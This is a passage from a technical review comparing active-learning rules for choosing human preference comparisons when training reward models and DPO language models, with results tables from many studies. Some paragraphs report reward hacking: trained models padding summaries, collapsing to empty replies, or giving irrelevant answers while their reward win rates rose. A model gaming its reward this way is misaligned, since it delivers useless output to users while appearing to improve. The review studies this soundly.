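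That left three possible explanations. Disagreement might have been a poor guide to where the model was wrong. The estimates might have been fine, but the rule for choosing pairs used them badly. Or all the pairs in the dataset might have been about equally informative, in which case no rule could have helped much.

To test the first, they needed to know the true probability that people would prefer each summary, which a single human label does not reveal. So they trained one reward model on the full human dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. If this oracle gave a summary a 70% chance of winning, the label went to that summary 70% of the time. They then trained ensembles on a subset of the data with the oracle's labels and computed two numbers for each test pair:

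- the ensemble's error, measured as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's
- the ensemble's disagreement, measured as the variance of the members' predictions.

If disagreement is a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty, the pairs with the most disagreement should also have the largest errors. The team measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42. Squaring 0.36 gives 0.13, so disagreement accounted for about 13% of the variation in error. An active learner that relied on disagreement would often request labels the model didn't need and skip pairs on which the model was confident but wrong.

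Even a perfect ensemble would have scored below 1, because disagreement indicates how large an error is likely to be, and the actual error on any one pair can be small by luck. Gleave and Irving did not work out what that score would have been, so it is hard to say how bad 0.36 is. The score rose with ensemble size, which suggests that part of the problem was having too few members. Gleave and Irving speculated that thousands might be enough.

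The ensemble's average predictions, by contrast, were well calibrated. When it predicted a 70% chance that people would prefer a summary, they preferred it about 70% of the time. Its total uncertainty was therefore about right, but it did not separate the epistemic part from the noise well.

They blamed the low correlation for most of the failure. They argued that the rule itself was probably not at fault, because a similar rule had worked for Christiano and colleagues in 2017. But the 2017 results varied widely between tasks, which weakens this argument.

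Gleave and Irving suspected that disagreement was uninformative because the ensemble members all started from the same pretrained model and were too alike. A walker's reward models start from random weights and can end up quite different from one another. Fine-tuning works well because the model stays close to the pretrained one, but this also keeps the members close to one another. If they are right, pretraining and active selection partly conflict as ways to save labels. Gleave and Irving suggested pretraining several smaller models separately, or building uncertainty into the pretrained model.

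They also warned that their design might understate the benefit of selection. The algorithm could only choose among pairs already in the dataset, and newly written pairs might have been more informative. A control agent, by contrast, keeps producing new clips as it improves, so its pool changes during training. Summarisation is also a fairly narrow task, on which random choice may be hard to beat.

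### A rule that also spreads labels over prompts

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, returned to the same human labels with a new rule, BAL-PM. For a prompt $x$ (here, a Reddit post) with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$, it picks the comparison that maximises

$$\hat U(x, y_1, y_2) + \beta\, \hat{\mathcal H}(X_{\text{tr}} \cup \{x\}).$$

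The first term, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), measures how much the ensemble members disagree. It is the entropy of their average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If two members predict 0.2 and 0.8, their average of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69 and each individual prediction has an entropy of 0.50, so the pair scores 0.19. If both predict 0.5, the pair scores 0. Melo and colleagues treat BALD as equivalent to the Variance rule.

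The second term is new. It estimates how widely the labelled prompts, $X_{\text{tr}}$, would be spread if $x$ joined them, and the constant $\beta$ sets its weight. The language model turns each prompt into a vector, so similar posts lie close together. Leaving out the parts that do not depend on $x$, the term is

$$\log D(x) - \frac{1}{d_X}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big),$$

where $D(x)$ is twice the distance from $x$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour among all the prompts, $n(x)$ counts the labelled prompts closer to $x$ than that neighbour, $d_X$ is a constant and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. With $d_X = 1$, the team's setting, the first labelled neighbour lowers the term by 1, the second by a half and the third by a third. A prompt in an unexplored region therefore gets a bonus, which shrinks as similar prompts receive labels.

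The term closely resembles PEBBLE's reward for unfamiliar postures, and Melo and colleagues cite that kind of exploration as a precedent. Here the term is meant to avoid repeated questions about the same Reddit post.

That danger is real because labelling happens in batches. Retraining a reward model after every answer from a large team of labellers is impractical, so the software chose 320 comparisons at a time. The pool held about 92,000 comparisons but only about 14,000 different posts, or six to seven comparisons per post. When the ensemble's uncertainty is high for one comparison on a post, it is probably high for the others too, and BALD's scores do not change until the next batch. BALD sometimes chose the same post more than ten times in one batch, and only about 70% of the posts in a batch were distinct. With BAL-PM, nearly every batch consisted entirely of different posts.

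Over five seeds, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same performance on the TL;DR test set, and 68% fewer on the news articles. All the training labels came from Reddit, so the second figure means that a reward model trained on well-chosen Reddit posts performed better on unfamiliar text.

BALD alone again failed to beat random selection on TL;DR, though it did help on the news articles. BAL-PM also beat three rules that add randomness to BALD's choices (SoftmaxBALD, SoftRankBALD and PowerBALD) on both test sets. When Melo and colleagues switched to base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM's label saving on TL;DR stayed at 31 to 33%, and BALD still gave none.

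BAL-PM did worse when it selected for diversity alone, without its disagreement term. Replacing that term with total uncertainty, which includes label noise, also made it worse. On summaries, then, separating out the noise and spreading the labels both helped. In B-Pref's test on the simulated Quadruped, the entropy rule, which also includes noise, did about as well as ensemble disagreement, and spreading labels over dissimilar clips did not help. The ranking of rules therefore did not carry over, at least between these two experiments.

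The saving is less impressive in practice because the team measured it by log-likelihood and did not use the reward model to fine-tune a language model. Log-likelihood here is the average logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the human's actual choice. To argue that a better log-likelihood leads to a better policy, the team cited earlier work and ran a toy example in which prompts and responses were single numbers.

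The reported saving also leaves out the 33,083 validation labels that the team used to decide when to stop training and to tune the rule's settings. That is more than the roughly 24,000 labels in the training runs. Random selection also used the validation labels for early stopping, so the comparison is not meaningless, but anyone starting a new dataset would have to pay for those labels or manage without them.

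### What changed between the two studies

| | Gleave and Irving | Melo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 417 million parameters, fine-tuned throughout | 7 billion parameters, frozen |
| Ensemble | Fine-tuned copies of the whole model | Small networks on top of the frozen model |
| Choice of comparison | Best of 16 random candidates | Best 320 from the whole remaining pool |
| Labels | 4,096 | About 24,000 |
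| Measure | Accuracy | Log-likelihood |
| Disagreement alone | No significant gain | No gain on TL;DR, some on news |
| Disagreement and prompt diversity | Not tested | 33% fewer labels on TL;DR, 68% fewer for news |

BALD had the larger model, the bigger budget and the finer measure but still gained nothing on TL;DR, so these were not enough to make disagreement useful there. The gain came from adding a diversity term. The members of the 2024 ensemble shared even more than those of 2022, since they all used features from the same frozen model. Separately pretrained members are therefore not necessary for saving labels, provided that the selection rule also accounts for diversity.

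Melo and colleagues argue that duplicates also explain the earlier failure, but this is less clear because Gleave and Irving chose each comparison from 16 random candidates. With 14,000 posts in the pool, only about one draw in a hundred would include two comparisons on the same post. The rule could still have picked the same post again in later draws, but it could not have filled a batch with copies. The two studies may have got the same null result for different reasons, poor uncertainty estimates in 2022 and duplicated posts in 2024.

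### Newer rules for frozen models

Most of the work since then also freezes the language model and trains only a small reward model on its features. Retraining then takes little compute, and researchers can borrow from experimental design, a branch of statistics that has studied for decades how to choose informative measurements.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, compared eight selection rules on two datasets and three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their proposed rule, D-optimal design, treats the reward as a weighted sum of the features in the network's last layer. Let $\Delta_i$ be the difference between the feature vectors of the two responses in pair $i$, and $\hat p_i$ the predicted probability that the first one wins. The rule looks for the batch $\mathcal C$ with the largest determinant

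$$\left|\sum_{i \in \mathcal C} \hat p_i (1 - \hat p_i)\, \Delta_i \Delta_i^{\top}\right|.$$

The factor $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$ is 0.25 when both responses are equally likely to be preferred and 0.09 when one has a 90% chance, so the rule favours pairs with near-even odds. The determinant grows when the pairs differ from each other in many directions, so a batch of near-copies gets a low score. The rule therefore encourages diversity without the separate term that BAL-PM adds.

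The rule can favor toss-ups without wasting labels because all pairs share the same weights in this model, so even a noisy answer about one close pair gives information about many others. Asking for more labels in a direction that earlier ones have already covered becomes wasteful, so one version of the rule takes past labels into account.

Shen and colleagues report that two rules from experimental design gave the best and most stable results across these set-ups. They also found that labels were more useful when people could compare responses to different prompts. This fits the Bradley-Terry model, where ordinary labels compare responses to the same prompt and so do not connect the scores of different prompts. The method relies on a linear approximation of a deep reward model, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that the quality of such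 approximations has not been fully studied.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design has the wrong goal, because it aims to estimate all the weights precisely, whereas a reward model mainly has to identify the better response. Their rule scores each pair by the uncertainty in its estimated reward difference minus the size of that difference. Suppose the estimated difference is $2.0 \pm 1.5$ for one pair and $0.3 \pm 0.5$ for another. The first pair is more uncertain, but its winner is already clear, so it scores $1.5 - 2.0 = -0.5$. The second scores $0.5 - 0.3 = 0.2$, so the rule selects it for labeling.

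They tested their rule on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless responses, using frozen features from the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. They chose labels in batches of 50 and averaged results over 50 runs, ten times as many runs as in either of the earlier studies. Their rule was consistently more accurate than random selection and four other baselines. D-optimal design did well early and then stalled, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and nearly caught up with their rule, so the ranking of these two baselines depends on when labeling stops.

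Zhao and Jun also checked whether the better reward models picked better responses. For each of 1,000 new prompts, the reward model chose one of eight answers from another language model, and two larger reward models judged the choice. The new rule beat every baseline at all three label budgets, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. This test is closer than accuracy to what a chatbot's users would notice, but it does not involve training the chatbot.

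Selection has also worked for process reward models, which judge the individual steps of a solution instead of comparing whole responses. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) compared training on 256,000 examples drawn from those its method had selected with training on the same number drawn at random from a pool of over a million. The selected examples gave consistently better results on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in reasoning. Judging whether a step is correct depends less on taste than judging which summary is better, so noise probably interferes less with selection.

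Human labels may also cause problems in control tasks. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) tested several active methods on simulated control tasks. With an error-free scripted teacher, the paper's own method usually matched or beat the other algorithms. With crowd-sourced human labels, no method did better with active selection than with random selection. None of the methods learned the human preferences well, so this is weak evidence about active selection. Still, it means that the labellers, and not only the language model, could have contributed to the 2022 failure on summaries.

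### How alike are models with the same pretraining?

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) provides the most direct evidence on whether shared pretraining makes ensemble members too similar. The team pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed within a size. The seed set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times on human preferences, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per size and task.

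The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they differed when scoring new outputs from a language model. The table shows how often two reward models ranked a pair of new TL;DR summaries differently.

| Parameters | Same pretrained model | Separately pretrained models |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 9.6% | 18.9% |
| 770 million | 11.4% | 22.0% |
| 3 billion | 14.1% | 21.9% |

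At the two smaller sizes, separate pretraining roughly doubled the disagreement among ensemble members. Gleave and Irving's 417M model falls between these sizes, so their suspicion that their ensemble members were too alike seems justified. However, their models had a different architecture, and their ensembles had extra sources of variety.

*Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) provides evidence for the same conclusion, though on a task unrelated to preferences. It compared 278 models that differed only in their pretraining seed and found large differences in how well they generalised after fine-tuning. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually had a much smaller effect.

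*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) takes a more optimistic view of shared pretraining. It trained ten reward heads on one frozen 2-billion-parameter model and concludes that their disagreement reflects meaningful variance in the learned preferences, not just noise. Even if that is true, disagreement could still be a weak guide to the ensemble's errors. The oracle test measured how well disagreement tracks those errors.

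More disagreement among reward models is useful only if it occurs where the models are wrong. Some of it apparently does, because averaging the models' scores led to better choices of summaries, which would not happen if all the models made the same mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues used 3-billion-parameter reward models to pick the best of 64 summaries, ensembles whose members were pretrained separately had a win rate of 90.0% against the starting model's summaries. Ensembles whose members shared a pretrained model reached 87.3%, and single reward models reached 85.3%.

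However, all the ensemble members agreed on some errors. Reinforcement learning against the separately pretrained ensemble doubled the length of the summaries, and about half of a chat assistant's answers were lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. An active learner that relied on disagreement would not select such outputs for labeling, though a few labels there could be very useful.

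Eisenstein and colleagues built their ensembles to resist reward hacking and did not use them to choose comparisons. Neither Gleave and Irving nor Melo and colleagues tried selection with separately pretrained members, so none of the three studies measured how many labels the extra disagreement would save.

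## Active selection of comparisons in direct preference optimisation

The summarisation studies stopped at the reward model. DPO experiments can show whether better-chosen labels lead to a better language model, because the labels train that model directly. But without an ensemble, researchers needed another way to guess which labels would be useful.

Four papers from 2024 and 2025 report success with active selection, each using a different rule to choose comparisons. A 2026 paper tested one of these rules on newer models and found no consistent gain over random selection.

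### Labelling the pairs with the largest reward gap

Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, selected comparisons using DPO's implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$, which is positive if training has made the response more likely and negative if less likely. The current model writes two responses to each prompt, and the rule picks the pairs with the largest gap $|\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)|$, for which the model predicts a winner most confidently. PEBBLE's entropy rule instead picked pairs with predictions near 50%.

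The argument for choosing pairs with large gaps comes from DPO's gradient, which gives each label a weight of $\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l) - \hat r(x,y_w))$. A gap of 2 means the model gives one response an 88% chance of winning. The label's weight is then 0.12 if the labeller agrees with the model and 0.88 if not. A pair with no gap has a weight of 0.5 either way. Going by the weights alone, large-gap pairs get more weight on average than pairs with no gap only if the model ranks more than half of the large-gap pairs wrongly. Large-gap pairs might still be worth labelling for other reasons, for instance because their differences are easier to judge.

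Muldrew and colleagues tested the rule on two tasks. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to finish film reviews positively and an 805-million-parameter Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts from TL;DR. In each round, they generated response pairs for about 4,000 review prompts or 2,000 Reddit posts, sent the top 128 pairs to GPT-4 for labelling, and retrained the model from its starting weights on all the labels so far. They also tried choosing prompts by the entropy of the model's responses, either alone or as a filter before the gap rule.

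The table gives win rates averaged over nine runs. GPT-4 judged each output against the starting model's output for reviews and against a human-written summary for TL;DR.

| Task | Labels | Random | Entropy | Largest gap | Entropy, then largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Reviews | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Reviews | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
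| Reviews | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| TL;DR | 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| TL;DR | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| TL;DR | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| TL;DR | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

As expected, the choice of selection rule made no difference for the first 128 labels. Before training, the model and its reference are identical, so every implicit reward is zero and the gap rule cannot rank the comparisons. After that, the gap rule beat random selection by 2 to 6 points on reviews and 1 to 4 points on summaries. Entropy alone did about as well as random selection on reviews and slightly better on summaries.

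On reviews, the combined rule reached 89% with 512 labels, while random selection needed 768 to reach 88%, a saving of about a third. A similar estimate isn't possible for summaries, because the win rate under random selection rose by only one point between 256 and 512 labels.

The team also checked which pairs the gap rule had chosen. The model had ranked many of them confidently and wrongly, so the assumption behind the rule was at least partly correct.

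### Labelling only the uncertain pairs

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, prefer small gaps. Their method, ADPO, goes through a dataset of about 62,000 prompts, each with two responses. If the implicit reward gap is below a threshold, it uses the human label. If the gap is larger, it trains on the model's own prediction, called a pseudo-label. (The formula printed in the paper has the inequality the other way round. But the accompanying text describes this version, and the number of labels rises with the threshold, as it should.)

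The team fine-tuned Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, and averaged its scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and truthfulness.

| Method | Human labels | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0 | 57.29 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| DPO, full dataset | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 38,000–43,000 | 58.44–58.50 |

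ADPO reportedly beats ordinary DPO with about half the labels. But ordinary DPO gained only 0.06 points from its last 26,000 labels, so stopping it early saved nearly as many labels without any selection. When ADPO selected comparisons to label but did not train on pseudo-labels (the model's own predictions of the preferred response), it did slightly worse than ordinary DPO with 35,700 labels. Its advantage therefore seems to come from the pseudo-labels rather than from the selection.

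Even that advantage depends on one benchmark. ADPO led full DPO by 3.6 points on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, but trailed it by an average of 0.3 points on the other five benchmarks. The scores also have no error margins.

Ji and colleagues prove a limit on the number of labels that a simplified relative of ADPO uses. The limit doesn't depend on how long training continues, and it holds if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the best response is better than the rest by some minimum margin. They acknowledge that the proof does not cover ADPO itself.

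Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, note that a label can update the model in only two ways, depending on which response wins. Their rule, SHARP, evaluates both possible updates before anyone labels the pair, then ranks pairs by the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare an asset's average return with its volatility. Here the ratio is the average size of the two updates divided by their standard deviation.

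For DPO, the sizes of the two updates are proportional to $1-p$ and $p$, where $p$ is the model's predicted probability that the first response wins. If both outcomes count as equally likely, the ratio is

$$\frac{\tfrac12\,[(1-p) + p]}{\tfrac12\,|(1-p) - p|} = \frac{1}{|2p-1|}.$$

It is highest at $p = 0.5$, so on this definition SHARP favours small gaps, as ADPO does. A second version, W-SHARP, weights the two outcomes by the model's predictions.

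Belakaria and colleagues tested their rules on models including Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B, using Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. The rules used labels for less than 18% of the available pairs. Win rates against the responses people had preferred were up to 5% above the baseline. This was the best result across several models and datasets, so the typical gain was presumably smaller.

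### Estimating how much a label would teach

Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, choose pairs by their gradients. Let $g(x,y)$ be the gradient of the implicit reward with respect to the model's weights, and let $v = g(x,y_1) - g(x,y_2)$. The rule picks the pair with the largest

$$\sqrt{v^\top V^{-1} v},$$

where the matrix $V$ sums $v v^\top$ over the pairs already chosen. A pair scores highly if it would change the model in a direction that earlier labels haven't covered, and near-copies of labelled pairs score low. D-optimal design works in a similar way for reward models, but ActiveDPO takes its features from the language model under training. Of the four teams' rules, this one comes closest to measuring epistemic uncertainty, because a pair's score falls as similar pairs receive labels.

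A full gradient is as large as the model, so the team computed gradients only for a small set of added weights (a LoRA adapter) and compressed each gradient to 8,192 numbers. They also rescaled the gradients to equal magnitude. Without this step, the rule favoured short responses, and performance on long-form answers suffered.

The experiments used Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen3-4B on TL;DR summarisation and on WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions. In each round, the current model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, which made 3,000 pairs, and the rule chose 50 of them. A public reward model labelled the chosen pairs and later scored the trained model's responses to 100 prompts.

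ActiveDPO generally produced higher average rewards than random selection and two earlier active methods, including Muldrew and colleagues' rule. In one test, the other methods had nearly caught up by the last round. Lin and colleagues also note that selection tends to matter less for larger models. They show the gains only as curves and do not estimate how many labels the method saves.

The gap rule did well on Gemma-2B but did worse than random selection on Llama-2-7B. Lin and colleagues suggest that large gaps are useful early on, when the model often ranks pairs wrongly. Once it ranks most pairs correctly, the label for a large-gap pair usually has a weight near 0.12 instead of 0.88.

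They also found that two models may need different labels. They fine-tuned two copies of Gemma-2B on different data, then trained each copy separately on three preference datasets. The dataset that produced the best win rate for one copy produced the worst for the other. If a company plans to reuse its labels on a later model, choosing them to suit the current one is therefore risky.

### A test on newer models

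*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random selection with a rule modelled on the combined rule from 2024. This version ranks prompts by the entropy of the model's responses, then takes the pairs with the largest implicit reward gap. Lee and colleagues ran online DPO on Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, after a short round of fine-tuning on preferred responses.

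The experiments used three training sets of 10,000 examples each. Two came from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and the third came from UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions with ranked responses. The judges were three reward models and three versions of GPT-5. In each run, the same judge labelled the training pairs and determined the final win rate against the starting model. The team repeated every run with three random seeds.

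Random selection won all six comparisons in which a GPT-5 model was the judge:

| Training data | Judge | Model | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1% | 51.6% |
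| UltraFeedback | GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4% | 49.1% |

A win rate of 49% means that, according to the judge, training had not improved the model. Oh and colleagues summarise their findings as negligible improvement from active selection, but in these six cases it did harm.

With the reward models as judges, random selection had the higher average in 11 of 21 comparisons and active selection in 10. Some differences were large in one direction or the other, but many were smaller than the spread between seeds.

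Active selection was also slower, taking 181 seconds to choose pairs, label them and update the model, against 9 seconds for random selection, or about 20.2 times as long. This slowdown matters when a program provides the labels, but much less when people do. If each cycle covers 64 pairs, as the batch settings imply, active selection would add about seven and a half hours of computing to a run of 10,000 labels. People would need over 800 hours to provide those labels at the five minutes per comparison that Gleave and Irving assumed for summaries. Saving even 5% of the labels would easily justify the extra computing time, but the experiment detected no saving from this selection rule.

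### When the win rate rises and the model gets worse

Oh and colleagues also measured each model's average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks before and after training. In several runs, the win rate rose while accuracy fell sharply.

The clearest example is a Gemma-2B model trained with Beaver-7B, a reward model for safety. Its responses averaged 206 characters at the start and 4 characters after 300 training steps. From step 500 onwards, all 16 sampled responses were empty. By then, the model's win rate was above 70%. Empty responses are harmless, but a chatbot that gives only empty responses is useless.

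DeBERTa, a small reward model, led to a different failure. When asked what naphthalene does, a Llama-3.2-3B model trained on DeBERTa's labels responded with a remark about an election. In the harmlessness runs judged by DeBERTa, Qwen3-1.7B with random selection reached a win rate of 97.9% but lost 5.3 points of benchmark accuracy.

Active selection had its best results in settings like these. The table shows the change in Gemma-2B's benchmark accuracy after harmlessness training, in percentage points, with the standard deviation across seeds.

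| Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | −9.55 ± 15.90 | +0.06 ± 0.36 |
| DeBERTa | −12.35 ± 14.08 | −0.39 ± 0.84 |

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may stabilise training in fragile settings, even though it doesn't save labels. The evidence for this is weak, because two stable runs and one that lost about 28 points would produce almost exactly the Beaver result for random selection. The whole difference may therefore come from a single bad seed.

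Active selection did not always prevent a collapse. On UltraFeedback with DeBERTa as the judge, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9.42 ± 18.90 points under active selection and gained 1.11 ± 0.57 under random selection. Across all 27 comparisons, average accuracy fell by more than 5 points seven times with random selection and three times with active selection. These counts somewhat favour active selection, but they aren't strong evidence because each setting had only three seeds.

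Slower learning could explain part of the pattern. In the harmlessness runs with GPT-5-mini, active selection led to lower win rates but better benchmark scores on all three models. If the rule mostly picked pairs that the model already ranked correctly, their labels would have had small weights and the model would have changed less, with smaller gains in win rate and smaller losses on the benchmarks. Comparing the two methods at the same KL divergence from the starting model would test this.

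Benchmark accuracy may also fail to reveal a collapse. These benchmarks compare the probabilities that a model assigns to ready-made answers, so a model could still score well after learning to give empty replies. A stable score in the Beaver runs therefore does not prove that the model was still writing usable responses.

### How far the studies conflict

| Study | Pairs preferred | Source of responses | Labels | Main measure |
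|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muldrew and colleagues | Largest reward gap | Current model | Up to 768 | Win rate |
| Ji and colleagues | Small reward gap | Fixed dataset | 32,000, plus pseudo-labels | Benchmarks |
| Belakaria and colleagues | Highest Sharpe ratio | Fixed dataset | Under 18% of the pairs | Win rate |
| Lin and colleagues | Gradients unlike those already covered | Current model | 50 per round | Average reward |
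| Oh and colleagues | High response entropy, then largest gap | Current model | About 10,000 | Win rate and benchmarks |

The results directly conflict only for the largest-gap rule, with or without the entropy filter. In 2024, it helped two models of under a billion parameters. Lin and colleagues found that it helped one larger model but did worse than random selection on another. Oh and colleagues then found no reliable benefit on four newer models. The original gains may well be real, since they held up over nine runs, but the later results give little reason to expect them on a current model.

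The number of labels could explain part of the difference. On film reviews, the gap rule's lead over random selection shrank from 6 points at 256 labels to 2 points at 768. By 10,000 labels it might have vanished even on the original model. Oh and colleagues report results at the end of training, so their tables would not show an early lead over random selection that later disappeared. The training methods also differed. The 2024 experiments restarted from the original weights after each batch, while Oh and colleagues kept updating the same model.

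Oh and colleagues offer another explanation, that pretraining leaves little for selection to add and that a model's own responses are already a rich source of comparisons. The use of a model's own responses cannot explain the conflicting results by itself, because Muldrew and colleagues also drew their pairs from the current model, as did Lin and colleagues.

The negative result does not refute the other three positive papers, which use different rules. But ADPO's own ablation is consistent with it, since selection without pseudo-labels brought no benefit. SHARP still needs an independent test. ActiveDPO has the strongest case, partly because it is the only one of these rules that explicitly avoids redundant labels. Diversity was also decisive for Melo and colleagues' reward models.

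But ActiveDPO's measure of success is weak. For WebGPT, Lin and colleagues used a public DeBERTa reward model both to label pairs and to score the results. The same reward model later rewarded Oh and colleagues' models for irrelevant answers. The ActiveDPO runs used far fewer labels and may never have reached that stage, but a higher average reward from this model is not enough to show that the answers improved.

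Researchers have not settled whether to choose pairs with large or small gaps in predicted quality. In *Active Reward Modeling*, the conference version of their work on experimental design, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) recommend moderate reward differences. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) collects responses from many language models and introduces two rules that favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality. These rules are meant to give the model a clearly better response to learn from, whereas Muldrew and colleagues chose large gaps hoping that the predicted winner would turn out to be wrong.

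None of the five DPO papers selects pairs by ensemble disagreement, so none tests the technique that Christiano and colleagues used on control tasks. "Entropy" also means different things in the control and DPO papers. PEBBLE measured the entropy of a predicted preference, whereas Muldrew and colleagues and Oh and colleagues measured the entropy of the model's responses, which is high when many different responses are likely. A prompt can have high response entropy even if the model is certain which of its two responses people would prefer. Their estimate also tends to favour prompts with long answers, because it adds up log-probabilities over every token.

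## Choosing responses by reward uncertainty during online training

The summarisation studies trained only an ensemble of reward models, and the DPO studies trained only a policy. Researchers at Google DeepMind have since used both for a language model, as Christiano and colleagues did for simulated robots, and report matching ordinary offline training with less than a tenth of the labels. However, a program supplied the labels, and an unknown share of the saving comes from training online rather than from choosing better comparisons.

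### The forerunner with a fixed language model

The work began with a simpler experiment in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, where Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model but left the language model, Gemini Nano, unchanged. They had Gemini Nano write 100 responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest predicted reward, so that a better reward model would select better answers. This best-of-100 method takes less compute than reinforcement learning and has fewer settings to tune.

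Each round of training covered 32 prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. Gemini Nano wrote 100 candidate responses to each prompt, a selection rule picked two of them, and a simulated labeller chose the winner. The labeller was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini Pro, and it agreed with about 75% of the human labels in Anthropic's test data. It sampled its choices from Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always choosing the higher-scoring response, so it made the same choice on a repeated comparison only about 62% of the time on average. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another more often than that, although they compared different responses.

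Each sampled prompt gets one label, and the rule only decides which two responses to compare. A batch therefore can't fill up with comparisons for one prompt, as it could with Melo and colleagues' fixed pool.

Dwaracherla and colleagues compared four rules:

- Passive selection takes two random responses.
- Boltzmann selection favours responses with a high predicted reward, using a single reward model and no estimate of uncertainty.
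- Infomax takes the pair with the highest ensemble disagreement, measured across ten small reward heads on top of Gemini Nano.
- Double Thompson sampling draws two of the ten heads at random and compares the favourite response of one with the favourite of the other.

They tested the resulting reward models on 2,048 new prompts, with the same simulated labeller comparing each best-of-100 response with an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. Double Thompson sampling did best on average over five seeds. It needed about a tenth as many labels to reach the win rate that passive selection reached with 30,000. It also did much better than Boltzmann, the best rule they found that used no uncertainty estimates.

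Infomax did very well in the early rounds and later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. The team attributes this to infomax treating any information about rewards as useful, even information about a response that earlier labels have shown to be poor. Double Thompson sampling compares only responses that at least one head scores highest.

The test probably made passive selection look worse than it would elsewhere. The final system always uses the top-scoring response of 100, but a random pair includes one of the best five only about 10% of the time. The passive reward model therefore learned mostly from mediocre responses and then had to pick out excellent ones. Any rule that favours good responses avoids this mismatch, with or without an ensemble, so the comparison with Boltzmann is better evidence that uncertainty estimates helped than the comparison with passive selection.

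One test prompt shows how uncertainty estimates can help. The simulated labeller preferred response A to response B 57.5% of the time. At some points in training, the ensemble wrongly favoured B, but its margin of error still allowed for A being better, and by 40,000 labels it favoured A. The reward model trained with Boltzmann selection ended up favouring B.

### Reward heads with a fixed random part

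Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, let the language model learn as well. Their policy is a version of Gemma with 9 billion parameters that had already gone through supervised fine-tuning, and the reward model starts from a copy of the same network. For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 responses, which makes 120 possible pairs. An ensemble of 100 reward heads predicts the winner of every pair, and the labeller receives the pair on which the predictions vary most:

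$$\arg\max_{y,\,y'} \operatorname{Var}_z\Big[\sigma\big(r_z(x,y) - r_z(x,y')\big)\Big],$$

where $z$ runs over the 100 heads. This is infomax again, and it is essentially the ensemble-disagreement rule that Christiano and colleagues used in 2017.

The 100 heads share a pretrained network, as did the ensemble members that Gleave and Irving suspected were too alike, but each head has a component designed to keep it different from the others. Each head adds the outputs of two small networks, a prior network with random weights that never change and a differential network that learns from the labels. Researchers call this design an ensemble with randomised priors.

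As an invented example, suppose many labels show that one kind of response is better than another by 0.2. The fixed random networks of two heads give gaps of 0.8 and −0.6. Their trained networks learn to add −0.6 and 0.8, so both heads predict a gap of 0.2. On a pair unlike any labelled so far, the trained networks have not learned the right corrections, so the fixed random networks keep the two heads' predictions apart. Disagreement should therefore be high where labels are missing and shrink as they arrive, as epistemic uncertainty does.

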